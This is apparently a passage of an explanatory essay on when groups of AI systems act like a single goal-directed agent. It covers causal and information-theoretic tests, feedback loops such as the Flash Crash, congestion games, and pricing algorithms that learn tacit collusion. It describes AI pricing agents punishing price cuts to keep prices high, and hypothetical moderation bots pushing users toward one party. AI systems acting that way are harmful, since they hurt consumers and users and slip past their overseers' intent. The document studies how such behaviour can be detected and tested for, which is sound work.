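Suppose a cleaning robot chooses between two moves at each step. The hypothesis that it is heading for the kitchen gives each move it makes a probability of 0.9, while the device hypothesis gives 0.5. If the kitchen hypothesis starts at odds of 1 to 1,000, ten such moves raise the odds to about 1 to 3, and twenty raise them to about 127 to 1. A goal fitted to each of the robot's moves would predict them even better, but it would take so long to describe that its starting probability would be tiny.

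*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises two objections to this approach. If a system makes only one choice between two options, its behavior is so simple that no goal could describe it more briefly. The method also considers only what a system actually does, so a rock of exactly the right size to block a pipe could pass for an agent that wants the pipe blocked.

### Changing what actions lead to

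Kenton and colleagues propose an experiment instead. They define agents, roughly, as systems that would change their policy, or rule for choosing actions, if their actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit fits this definition because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The rock does not fit because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

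The paper's worked example is a mouse on the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it intends with a probability of 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. Heading right gets it the cheese 70 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1). If an experimenter changes the setup so that the cheese is on the left nine times out of ten, heading right works only 30 percent of the time. A mouse that wants cheese will then switch to heading left once it has had a chance to learn about the change, while a mouse that goes right only out of habit will keep heading right.

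A thermostat alone isn't an agent by this definition, because if someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. But the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the heater. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, because the training process adapts to changed consequences but the finished policy generally doesn't.

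This matters for groups because selection is also a process that creates behavior. In the rural food trade, perhaps no haulier's program would adapt to a new subsidy, but the trade together with the selection of profitable programs could pass the test for having low losses as a goal. The test therefore distinguishes adaptation from accident, but not a planner from optimization pressure. To tell those two apart, we have to see whether the programs change their behavior before losing money, as a planner could, or only afterward.

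### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

Kenton's test gives a yes or no answer. MacDermott and colleagues instead measure the degree to which a system pursues a given goal, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG):

MEG(π) = max over π* of E[Σ(ln π*(D | s) − ln(1/n))]

Here π is the system's actual policy, D is the action it takes, s is what it can observe at the time and n is the number of actions available. The sum covers all its decisions, and E is the average over what happens when the system follows its policy. Each candidate π* is a policy that pursues the goal with a different degree of success. It is the most random policy that achieves that degree of success, which keeps assumptions beyond the goal to a minimum. MEG measures how much better the best of these policies predicts the system's actions than guessing uniformly at random does.

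For example, suppose a mouse can tell whether the cheese is to its left or right, and moves toward it 80 percent of the time. The best π* does the same, and the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's moves is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Blind guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went for the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score zero. A mouse that avoided the cheese 80 percent of the time would also score 0.19, because MEG indicates how unlikely it is that the result is an accident, whether the mouse seeks the cheese or avoids it.

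The goal that is always five scores zero because it predicts only random behavior. Any goal that the system can't affect also scores zero. However, a goal that rewarded the mouse for exactly the moves it made could still get a high score, so investigators have to specify in advance which outcomes they are considering. The rock would also still get the maximum score for stopping the water if we treated its size as a choice, because MEG depends on what a system does in one setting and not on how it would respond to a wider pipe. The maximum score also rises with the number of decisions, so a swarm could outscore a single agent just by making more of them.

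### When several agents amount to one

These methods are for single systems. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) extends the causal approach to groups. It first defines an agent, then gives the conditions under which a model with one agent can replace a model with many.

One definition of an agent starts from a rationality relation, which lists the policies that an agent with a given goal could rationally adopt in each situation. The situation includes other agents' policies and the effects of actions. In the simplest version, called best response, the list contains every policy that gives the highest expected score when everything else stays fixed. Something is an agent with that goal if its policy is on the list in every situation, including situations that only an experimenter would create.

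By this definition, anything is an agent if its goal is a constant score, because every policy is then equally good. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if it behaves differently in at least two situations. This excludes a rock but still allows some empty claims about goals. A program that changed its policy for no good reason would count as non-trivial because of the change, and it would still maximize a constant score. For the claim to be useful, the goal we choose must also make some of the program's possible responses mistakes.

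The second step is to compare a detailed model of the group with a simpler model in which one agent replaces several members. This requires a translation that specifies what the members' actions and any changes to their circumstances correspond to in the simple model. The simple model is a valid abstraction if making a change in the detailed model and translating the result gives the same probabilities as translating the change and making it in the simple model. If this holds, and the single agent meets the definition of an agent, the members form a collective agent.

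Jørgensen and colleagues apply this to the actor and critic from reinforcement learning. The critic tries only to predict the reward for each action, and the actor tries only to choose the action with the highest prediction. Neither tries to maximize the reward itself. In an invented example, the actor chooses between two advertisements. Ad A makes 20 percent of users anxious, and ad B 70 percent. Anxious users buy the product 90 percent of the time and calm users 10 percent. The critic predicts sales to 26 percent of users for A and 66 percent for B, so the actor shows B. If an experimenter swaps the buying habits of anxious and calm users, the predictions become 74 percent for A and 34 percent for B, and the actor switches to A.

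A single agent that wanted sales would make the same choices as the pair in both cases, and Jørgensen and colleagues prove that such an agent is a valid abstraction of the pair. In the first case, the pair has an incentive to make users anxious, although a standard analysis would find that neither the actor nor the critic has one. The proof assumes that the critic predicts accurately and adjusts when the world changes. If engineers had frozen the critic before the experimenter swapped the buying habits, the actor would have kept showing B, and the pair would no longer have behaved like an agent that wanted sales.

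Two agents can share a goal without forming a single agent. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1. Both get one point if they both choose 0, two points if they both choose 1, and nothing if they differ. A single agent controlling both choices would always choose 1 for both. But if both agents are choosing 0, neither can gain by switching alone, so the pair can remain stuck. The pair therefore isn't a collective agent with the shared goal if each agent makes its best response to the other's current choice. It becomes one if each agent assumes the other will adapt to its choice. Whether copies of one model form an agent may therefore depend on how they reason about each other as well as on their goals.

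Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that some groups can't become non-trivial agents. If each member's policy stays the same when the other members' policies or the effects of actions change, the group's policy does too. The result requires a description of the group that distinguishes the situations its members respond to. Suppose a shop's program closes the shop whenever it rains, but an observer records only whether it is a weekday. In a wet month, the shop would close on more weekdays, and the observer would think the program's weekday policy had changed, although its rule was the same.

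This result could help with checks of the kind Drexler recommends, in which AI systems criticize each other's work. If engineers could show that the critics' policies were fixed in this sense, they could rule out that the critics had formed a collective agent. This would be difficult to show for agents that learn from experience, or whose owners replace them when they perform badly. A group with fixed policies could still do harm, just as the rock can flood a house.

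### Voting rules that give a country a goal

Few real groups will match a single agent exactly, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how closely simulated countries do. They divided 1,000 citizens among five countries, each of which voted on how much to pollute. Citizens benefited from their own country's pollution up to a point, but total pollution harmed everyone. In the simple model, each country was an agent with a goal of the same form:

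U = Aq − Bq² − DQ²

Here q is the country's pollution, Q is the total for all five countries, and A, B and D represent the country's preferences. An agent with this goal will choose q = A/(2B) − (D/B)Q, so it will pollute less if other countries pollute more.

The experimenters changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and trained a neural network to translate each change into new preferences for the country. They tested its predictions on 500 changes it hadn't seen, under three voting rules. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rule, payments give citizens a reason to report their preferences honestly, and the country chooses the level with the greatest total benefit to its citizens. Under median voting, the country chooses the middle vote. Under the random dictator rule, one randomly chosen citizen decides.

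| Voting rule | Error if countries are agents | Error if nothing changes |
|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 |

Countries using the VCG rule are mathematically guaranteed to behave like agents with this kind of goal, because adding up the citizens' preferences gives a formula of the same form. The result for median voting is more informative because it wasn't guaranteed. Countries with random dictators pursued their dictator's goal on each occasion, but nobody could predict who the dictator would be, so their result doesn't show that they lacked goals.

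The comparison was also an easy test, because it didn't include a neural network that predicts pollution from the citizens' preferences without treating countries as agents. Such a network might have predicted pollution just as well. Jørgensen and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept and chose simplicity over realism. Their models describe groups that have settled into an equilibrium, not agents that keep adapting to each other in cycles. The researchers suggest applying the method to groups of language models but haven't done so.

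### Coordination among language models

Experiments on language models have tested whether a group's behavior contains information that its members' behavior doesn't contain separately, which is related to having a goal but different. Riedl and Rosas (2026) argue in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that a group's behavior is emergent only if it contains such information, known as synergy. For example, suppose two agents vote yes or no at random and an alarm sounds if their votes differ. Knowing one vote doesn't help us predict the alarm, but knowing both lets us predict it with certainty, so all the information is synergistic. If the two agents always cast the same vote, either vote gives us as much information as both, so the information is redundant.

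Synergy is hard to measure. The information that two agents provide about an outcome is the sum of four parts: what both provide (redundancy), what only the first provides, what only the second provides, and what they provide only in combination (synergy). Standard information theory gives only three equations for these four unknowns. Researchers therefore have to add a definition of one part, usually redundancy, and the proposed definitions can give different results. With six or more agents, the full calculation becomes impractical, so most studies measure synergy in pairs or small subsets.

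Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, applied the idea to a guessing game. Ten GPT-4.1 agents each chose a number from 0 to 50, trying to make their total match a hidden target. They didn't know how many others were playing or what the others had guessed, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. Identical strategies usually fail. If the target is 125 and every agent chooses 12, the total is 120. If they then all choose 13, the total is 130, and they can alternate between the two forever. To reach 125, they need to choose different numbers, for example five agents choosing 12 and five choosing 13.

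Each of the three conditions had 200 groups. In the first, agents received only the rules and advice to guess the midpoint of the remaining range. In the second, they also received a persona, such as a Serbian quantum engineer who likes classical music. In the third, they received a persona and an instruction to consider what others might guess and adjust their own guesses to complement them.

Riedl's main test for pairs measured how much the current guesses of two agents, taken together, revealed about their next guesses that neither revealed alone. Another test measured how well the guesses of three agents predicted the whole group's next error, a sign that agents were coordinating around the task:

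| Condition | Groups with significant synergy in pairs | Three agents predict the group's next error |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 37% | No |
| Persona | 44% | No |
| Persona and thinking about others | 18% | Yes |

Chance alone would produce about 5 percent in the middle column. Synergy was therefore most common in groups that showed no sign of coordinating around the task. Thinking about others made groups more stable and gave their members more distinct roles, but it didn't significantly change how often they found the target. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, although groups with more of both did better. Riedl interprets this to mean that agents need to share an objective and contribute different things.

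A third test compared how well the group's current error predicted its next error with how well the agents' separate guesses did:

S = I(V now; V next) − Σ I(X now; V next)

V is the group's error, X is one agent's guess, I is the information that one quantity provides about another, and the sum covers all ten agents. A positive S indicates synergy. Only 3.5 percent of groups had a significant result, fewer than expected by chance, but tests that pooled all the groups found strong evidence of synergy.

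The results also depended on the statistical corrections. In a stricter version of the test for pairs, Riedl sorted the guesses into three bins instead of two and removed the patterns that agents would produce by searching without coordinating. Only groups told to think about others then showed synergy. With a simpler correction for trends over time, only the other two conditions did. Riedl considers the stricter version a better test of coordination, but the reversal makes it hard to rely on either result. All this evidence also comes from one game, in which three other capable models showed synergy too, while the small model Llama 3.1 8B mostly failed to coordinate.

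Even a perfect measure of synergy wouldn't show whether a group had a goal. In the game, the experimenter supplied the goal. Riedl points out that synergy can arise in very simple systems and doesn't imply sophisticated thinking. A measure of synergy could also miss the groups that most resemble a single agent. According to Riedl and Rosas, perfectly synchronized or cloned parts provide only redundant information, so 1,000 copies of one AI system that always approved the same unsafe change would show no synergy.

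### Four practical tests

For a group of AI systems in use, investigators can combine these ideas into four tests. Each can give the wrong answer if used alone:

1. Disturb the group and see whether it compensates, especially by a route it hasn't used before. A thermostat compensates for a drop in temperature without planning anything, and selection can find a way around an obstacle by trial and error. A group that does have a goal may also fail to compensate because the obstacle is too large.
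2. Change what the group's actions lead to and see whether its behavior changes to suit. The group must have a way to learn about the change. Members can also adapt for their own reasons, so the change should affect the supposed group goal while leaving each member's task and its rewards alone.
3. Replace some members and see whether the aim survives. Competitive markets can pass this test without having a goal, as Critch's stories illustrate, and replacing one copy of a model with another tells us almost nothing. A small team with a definite goal may fail because the goal belonged to the member that left.
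4. Predict the group's behavior from a supposed group goal and from each member's task, then see which prediction does better in new conditions. Because members' behavior determines the group's behavior, a perfect model of the members could never lose. A group goal may therefore win only because nobody understands the members well enough.

*Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) recommends similar experiments to find the causes of collective behavior, varying what agents can see, the order in which they act, what they remember and how alike they are. If a pattern disappears when agents can't see each other's output, for example, it probably depends on their reactions to each other.

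The moderation bots that Hammond and colleagues imagined show how much the choice of experiment matters. Suppose the bots have been shifting users toward one political party. The platform could test how they respond to changed incentives by running them on simulated users who click and log off exactly as real users do but never change their political views. Bots that only seek engagement would behave as before. A group with the goal of changing opinions would have no reason to keep favoring the party once it learned that doing so didn't change users' views, except where the party's posts also raised engagement.

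Engineers might test compensation by restoring political balance to the feeds for a week, though this might not show whether the group had a political goal. If users still preferred one party's posts, the shift would resume either way. Stopping the bots from promoting political posts would reveal more. Bots that maximize engagement might promote football or recipes instead. If they began removing the other party's posts, even ones that kept users online, their assigned tasks would no longer explain their behavior.

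For the replacement test, engineers could build new bots on a different model and first run them as a separate group with similar users. If this group also favored the party, the cause would probably be the users' tastes. If it didn't, the engineers could replace half of the old bots with new ones. If the mixed group then favored the party as strongly as before, the new bots might have adopted a group goal, or they might only be imitating the old ones. To tell which, the engineers would have to repeat the test with the bots' decisions hidden from each other.

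The engineers could also predict the result of each of these experiments twice, once from the bots' assigned tasks and once from a political goal. If the predictions from the assigned tasks were at least as accurate, the engineers could concentrate on changing what the bots count as engagement.

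## Runaway feedback and joint optimization: how they differ

Engineers have to experiment on groups of AI systems mainly because they don't know every rule the members follow. In some simpler groups, we know the rules and can work out step by step what they produce. The result is sometimes runaway feedback, in which a quantity keeps growing or shrinking without any target, and sometimes joint optimization, in which the members' separate choices minimize or maximize some measure although no member is trying to.

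### A $23 million book about flies

In 2011, a member of Michael Eisen's biology laboratory went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54, but two sellers were each asking more than $1.7 million for a new copy. Eisen tracked the prices and worked out the rules behind them, which he described in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), a blog post that the AI Incident Database has archived. Once a day, a seller named profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new price.

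Each rule makes sense alone. Profnath's rule made its copy slightly cheaper than bordeebook's. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't own the book and would have to buy a copy if somebody ordered one, so it needed a margin. But together the rules multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, every day. The prices doubled about every three days, and the higher one peaked at $23,698,655.93. At that rate, a book priced at $135 would reach that peak in 51 days.

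This process had no target price. Profnath could have reversed the growth by asking less than 78.7 percent of its rival's price, which would have brought the product of the two multipliers below 1. Eventually somebody noticed, and profnath's price dropped to $106.23. Bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97, again 1.270589 times as much. Neither program had a rule for returning to the earlier level.

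### The Flash Crash

The book did little harm because nobody had to buy it, but feedback can do more damage when programs trade with each other. On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, the main American share indexes fell by 5 to 6 percent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a report by staff of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, reconstructs this "Flash Crash".

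The crash began in the market for the E-Mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. Bad news about European debt had already made traders nervous, and offers to buy had fallen by more than half since the morning. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at a rate equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. It sold all the contracts in 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same number had taken the company more than five hours, using a combination of manual trading and programs that also considered price and time.

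The first buyers probably included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very rapidly but hold few contracts at a time. These programs soon resold what they had bought, often to each other. The reselling increased trading volume, which made the fund's program sell faster.

Suppose, for simplicity, that there is no other trading, and that each contract the fund sells leads to m trades within the minute, including the fund's own sale. In the next minute, the fund will sell 0.09m contracts for each one it has just sold, so its sales will grow and the loop will run away if m is greater than about 11. Volume can easily grow that much faster than real demand. In one 14-second period, the high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

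The E-Mini's price fell by about 3 percent in four minutes, then by another 1.7 percent in 15 seconds. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Traders could still place, change or cancel orders during the pause, and the exchange then reopened the market with an auction. The price steadied and began to recover. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, said the pause had allowed traders to supply the orders that restored balance. CME Group has an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the timing of the recovery supports its account.

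The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51, while prices were rising rapidly. It had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause, so it sold more than half of the total during the recovery. It followed the same rule whether the market was falling or rising, which would be hard to explain if the fall had been its aim.

In the market for individual shares, many trading firms' systems had shut themselves off after the sudden fall. With few genuine offers left, some shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000. The exchanges later canceled such trades. The pause in the E-Mini had stopped buyers and sellers together, whereas these separate shutdowns removed buyers while other people's sell orders kept arriving.

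*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) examined trades by more than 15,000 accounts on the day of the crash and the three days before it, and classed 16 of the accounts as high-frequency traders. Together, these 16 never held more than about 4,000 contracts during the four days, and the relationship between their trading and price changes stayed the same as prices fell. Someone who had checked the programs on May 5 would therefore have seen the behavior that contributed to the crash the next day. A 2014 version of the paper concluded that these traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by demanding immediate trades ahead of others.

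It is uncertain how much of the fall feedback caused. In the 13 minutes before the pause, investors reducing their holdings sold about 30,000 more contracts than longer-term buyers took. Kirilenko and colleagues point out that, in economic theory, a large enough sale can crash a market simply because the usual middlemen can't hold that much. The fund's program and the resale loop then added to a real shortage of buyers.

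### Crowding a queue

Anthropic attributes the flood of requests in its job-queue experiment to similar agents making the same choice with no other way to coordinate. The flood looks like another runaway loop, but Anthropic doesn't report whether the agents sent requests faster as the queue became more crowded, so there may not have been a loop.

The flood of requests could persist even if the agents share no goal. Suppose ten agents compete for a system that accepts jobs in proportion to the requests each agent sends. If each sends one request a second, each gets 10 percent of the capacity. If one agent sends 30 a second while the others still send one, it gets 77 percent (30/39). If all ten send 30 a second, and that is the limit, each gets 10 percent again, but the system has to handle 30 times as many requests. An agent that then returned to one request a second would get less than half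 a percent.

Unlike the price of the book, this process settles into what economists call a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can do better by changing only its own choice. The agents could all do just as well with fewer requests, but they would have to change together. Anthropic suggests giving agents a shared forum to agree on rules, though its success would depend on their instructions and on how readily the underlying model collaborates.

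### Drivers who minimize a function together

For some games, mathematicians can say exactly what the players' separate choices optimize. Rosenthal (1973), in *A class of games possessing pure-strategy Nash equilibria*, proved that every game in a class now called congestion games has an equilibrium in which no player has to choose at random. In these games, players choose among shared resources, such as roads, and how well each resource serves its users depends on how many players use it.

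The proof relies on a function called an exact potential. Whenever one player switches, the potential changes by exactly as much as that player's own cost, according to *Minimizing Rosenthal's Potential in Monotone Congestion Games* (2024). Players who only want to reduce their own costs therefore also reduce the potential. Yildiz explains in *Potential Games* (2024) that if they switch one at a time and there are finitely many combinations of choices, they must eventually reach an equilibrium. In 1996, Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley proved that every game with an exact potential has the same structure as some congestion game.

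In a road network devised by the mathematician Dietrich Braess, lowering the potential can make everyone worse off. Suppose 2,000 drivers travel from a town to a factory each morning. The northern route starts with a narrow bridge, which takes n/50 minutes to cross when n cars use it, and continues on a highway that always takes 45 minutes. The southern route starts with a 45-minute highway and ends with a similar bridge. The drivers divide evenly between the routes, so each spends 20 minutes on a bridge and 45 on a highway, 65 in all.

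The city then opens a very short link from the far end of the northern bridge to the near end of the southern one. The first driver to try it crosses both bridges, avoids both highways and arrives in 40 minutes. Other drivers follow:

| Drivers using the link | Minutes by the link | Minutes by either old route | Total minutes for all drivers | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 65 | 130,000 | 110,000 |
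| 1,000 | 60 | 75 | 135,000 | 90,000 |
| 2,000 | 80 | 85 | 160,000 | 80,000 |

At every stage the link is quicker than the old routes, so drivers keep switching until all of them use it. Everyone then takes 80 minutes instead of 65, and anyone who went back to an old route alone would take 85.

To calculate the potential, we take each road in turn and add the time that the first car would need if it were alone, the time the second would need once it joined, and so on up to the last car. With thousands of cars, this is nearly the same as the area under a curve, and *Learning Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games* (2014) gives a formula equivalent to:

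V = Σ ∫ c(u) du, from u = 0 to u = n

Here n is the number of cars on a road, c(u) is the time the road takes with u cars, and the sum covers all the roads. Before the link opens, each bridge contributes 1,000²/100 = 10,000 and each highway 45,000, for a total of 110,000. Once everyone uses the link, each bridge contributes 40,000 and the highways contribute nothing.

The potential fell by 27 percent while the total driving time rose by 23 percent. The two measures differ because the potential leaves out the delay that each driver imposes on the others. A driver who joins 1,000 others on a bridge adds about 20 minutes to the potential, which is the driver's own crossing time. But the driver also delays each of the others by a fiftieth of a minute, and so adds about 40 minutes to the total driving time.

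Drivers don't need to know that the potential exists. An observer who knows about it can predict how traffic will settle after a change to the roads, but could make the same prediction by working out each driver's quickest route. List's argument therefore gives us no reason to say that the traffic has a goal.

Many games have no potential. In rock, paper, scissors, the loser of any round could have won by choosing differently, so players who keep switching to the winning choice end up back where they started. A potential would have to fall with every switch and still return to its starting value, which is impossible.

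### Random traders in an efficient market

The drivers at least choose sensibly for themselves. In 1993, the economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder published experiments with "zero-intelligence" traders, programs that named random prices and had no memory, learning or strategy. The programs traded in a double auction, a market in which buyers and sellers both call out prices and a deal takes place when a buyer offers at least what a seller asks. When a rule prevented the programs from trading at a loss, the market achieved nearly all the possible gains from trade, about as much as markets with human traders did. The market achieved less of those gains without the rule.

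The market's rules were mostly responsible for this outcome. Suppose one buyer values an item at $10 and another values it at $4. If each offers a random amount up to that value, the first will outbid the second 80 percent of the time. Because the highest offer takes priority, the item usually goes to the buyer who values it more, although neither program has compared the two values.

A group of AI agents may therefore optimize well even if each agent is weak. However, the optimization in a double auction is narrow, since it only distributes goods among traders and doesn't require anyone to plan. It also counts only the traders' own gains, so an equally efficient market in water could drain a source that other people depend on. The result was also by design, because people developed double auctions to match buyers with sellers.

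### Why a market need not behave like one buyer

A market of people with perfectly consistent preferences can have no consistent preferences of its own, so we can't assume it behaves like one large agent, even if it can be efficient without intelligent traders. Suppose two shoppers have $12 each. One buys six loaves of bread first and spends the rest on milk. The other buys six bottles of milk first and spends the rest on bread.

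| Prices | First shopper | Second shopper | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bread $2, milk $1 | 6 bread, 0 milk | 3 bread, 6 milk | 9 bread, 6 milk |
| Bread $1, milk $2 | 6 bread, 3 milk | 0 bread, 6 milk | 6 bread, 9 milk |

Together, they buy more bread when it is expensive. At the first set of prices, they spend $24 on nine loaves and six bottles, though six loaves and nine bottles would have cost only $21. At the second set, they buy six loaves and nine bottles, though nine loaves and six bottles would have cost only $21. A single buyer with fixed tastes who always wanted more of both goods would never make both choices.

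In the early 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved, much more generally, that if an economy has at least as many consumers as goods, total demand can respond to prices in almost any way, even if every consumer is rational. The main restrictions are that demand can't jump, that only relative prices matter, and that the value of what people buy must equal the value of what they sell.

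This also limits Omohundro's argument that exploitation will make agents coherent. The inconsistency in their combined purchases harms neither shopper, so neither has a reason to change. The theorem shows only that a market need not behave like one buyer, but some markets do. If both shoppers had the same tastes and the same budget, their total purchases would always be double those of one shopper. A market of identical AI purchasing agents with equal budgets could therefore behave much more like a single consumer than a market of different people does.

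### What happens when someone intervenes

Runaway feedback doesn't compensate for interference. A five-second pause helped end the fall in the E-Mini, even though the original seller kept selling. Resetting the price of the book also stopped its rise, although the growth would have started again if both sellers had kept their multipliers. At the old rate, the higher of the two prices would have passed $1 million again in just over five weeks. This renewed growth would not have been persistence toward a target, because the price would have grown by the same percentage each day whether it restarted at $100 or $1,000. A process heading for a particular price would have slowed down as it got close.

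Joint optimization does compensate for disturbances. Suppose the link is closed and roadworks add ten minutes to the northern route. Drivers will switch to the southern route until both routes take 70 minutes, with 750 drivers on the northern and 1,250 on the southern. If the city sends some of them back to the northern route for a day, they will return to the southern route the next morning.

Weak remedies may therefore have no effect. Suppose the city reopens the link with a toll, and drivers consider paying a dollar as bad as a minute's delay. With a $4 toll, all 2,000 drivers will still use the link, because the drive and the toll together are as bad as an 84-minute drive, and the old routes take 85 minutes. An official who didn't know how the roads worked might conclude that the drivers were determined to use the link. A $25 toll would keep everyone off. At $22.50, about 250 drivers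 would use it, and total driving time would be slightly lower than before the city built it.

These differences affect how far to accept Carlsmith's presumption that people can contain harm that nothing is trying to sustain. The presumption is strongest for runaway feedback, if somebody can interrupt the loop in time. The E-Mini's price fell by more than 5 percent in four and a half minutes, so the exchange needed a safeguard set up in advance. With joint optimization, there may be more time, but people have to find out what the group's choices depend on and change it enough. Even so, nothing in the traffic prevents the city from closing the link, which would bring everyone's journey back to 65 minutes.

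### How one can turn into the other

A group can lose its ability to optimize if its members all learn at once. Suppose the link is closed and every car's navigation program runs on the same model, which picks whichever route was quicker the day before. All 2,000 cars will take one route one day and the other route the next, and the trip will always take 85 minutes instead of the 65 minutes of an even split. Yildiz's guarantee doesn't apply because the drivers aren't switching one at a time. If only a tenth of the drivers on the slower route switched each day, the split would be 1,063 to 937 after six days.

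Selection can have the opposite effect and give a runaway process something like a target. Suppose many pairs of sellers use rules like profnath's and bordeebook's, but each pair stops raising its prices at a different limit. Suppose also that customers will pay at most $100. Pairs with higher limits eventually sell nothing, while those with much lower limits earn less than they could. If sellers copy the most profitable settings, limits near $100 will spread. If customers later refuse to pay more than $80, limits near $80 will replace them. Each program still only multiplies a number and stops at a limit, but the population now adjusts to changes as the drivers do.

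The rural food trade combines both processes. One well-placed subsidy might stop the feedback in which each dropped route shrinks the loads on the next. But selection among the programs may then favor another way to avoid small deliveries.

The example of the sellers leaves out undercutting. If one seller charged $90, it could take all the customers, and the other could then charge $85. Repeated undercutting would normally bring prices down toward cost, even if the sellers would earn more together at $100. Prices will stay high only if something makes undercutting unprofitable, and pricing programs can learn from experience to punish a rival's price cuts.

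## Pricing algorithms that keep prices high without an agreement

Suppose two shops each earn $100 a day when both charge high prices and $80 when both charge low ones. If one shop undercuts the other, it earns $140 that day. But if its rival responds by charging low prices for the next five days, the shop gains $40 and then loses $100, so undercutting loses money overall. Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices above the competitive level without an agreement. Of the cases where several simple systems sustain an outcome together, researchers have measured this one best, because they can calculate in advance what competition and monopoly would each produce.

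### How two programs learned to punish price cuts

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let pairs of pricing programs compete in a simulated market. The two products were similar but not identical, so the more expensive seller still kept some customers. If each item costs $1 to make, the competitive price (the single-period Nash equilibrium) is about $1.47, and a monopolist who owned both sellers would charge about $1.92.

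The programs used Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps a table that estimates the long-run profit from every price it could charge, given the prices both sellers charged in the previous period. With 15 possible prices, there are 225 combinations of previous prices and 3,375 entries in the table. After each period, the program updates one entry:

Q(s, p) ← (1 − α)Q(s, p) + α[π + δ max Q(s′, p′)]

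Here, s is the previous pair of prices, p is the price the program has just charged, π is the profit it earned, and s′ is the new pair of prices. The last term is the highest estimate for any price p′ the program could charge next. The number δ determines how much future profit counts, and α determines how much one experience changes the estimate. The programs chose prices at random at first, then increasingly chose whichever price had the highest estimate. They knew nothing about demand, couldn't send messages and had no instruction to cooperate.

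To measure the result, Calvano and colleagues located the sellers' profit between two benchmarks:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Δ is the share of the gap between competitive and monopoly profits that a seller earns. If a seller would earn $22 under competition and $34 under monopoly, a Δ of 85 percent means it earns about $32. Across 10,000 combinations of settings for learning and exploration, Δ ended up between 70 and 90 percent. It averaged 85 percent in the settings studied most closely.

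High profits might mean that the programs had learned to collude, or only that they had failed to discover that undercutting was profitable. To tell which, the experimenters waited until a pair had settled, forced one program to undercut for a single period, and then let it follow its own rule again. When the original price was $1.78, the other program cut its price to about $1.54, whatever the size of the forced cut. Both programs then gradually raised their prices, usually returning to the old level after five to seven periods. In more than 95 percent of cases, the program that had undercut earned less overall than it would have by keeping its price high.

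This response is relevant to whether the pair has a goal because it shows that the pair compensates for a disturbance. The two programs that priced the book about flies, by contrast, had no price to return to. Returning to an old price isn't enough to show a goal, since a ball in a bowl also rolls back to the bottom. But when Calvano and colleagues forced small price cuts, both of their programs first went below the forced price and only then raised their prices. The researchers argue that this would be hard to explain as a mechanical return to rest but makes sense as punishment.

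The high prices also depended on whether the programs could punish price cuts and whether the threat of punishment affected their choices. Programs with no memory of past prices earned only slightly more than they would have under competition. When programs gave future profit little weight, Δ fell to 16 percent, and the limited choice of prices could account for about 12 points of that.

### Petrol stations in Germany

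Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied how the stations' margins changed, meaning the difference between what they charge for fuel and what they pay for it. There was no published list of stations using the software, so the researchers inferred which ones did from abrupt changes in how each station set its prices. Most of these changes occurred around the time the software became widespread.

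Stations that adopt software may differ from other stations in ways that also affect their margins. For instance, a manager who expects a good year may be more willing to invest. The researchers therefore used adoption by a brand's headquarters to predict adoption by its stations, since headquarters' decision should depend less on conditions at any one station.

Margins rose only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, they rose only if every station adopted the software. In a 2020 version of the study, Assad and colleagues estimated that margins in two-station markets rose by 28 percent (for example, from 10 cents a liter to 12.8 cents) when both stations adopted the software and didn't change when only one did.

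This pattern counts against the innocent explanation that the software is better at judging demand, because better judgment should also have helped stations with no competitors. But the researchers inferred which stations used the software and couldn't inspect its rules, so the study doesn't show that the programs punished price cuts. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov, conclude only that adoption "may have softened competition".

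### Sellers that run on language models

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put a GPT-4 agent in charge of each seller's prices in the market that Calvano's team had used. In each of 300 periods, an agent saw prices and its own sales and profits from the last 100 periods, along with notes it had written for itself. They instructed each agent to maximize long-run profit, without mentioning cooperation or that the other seller was also a machine.

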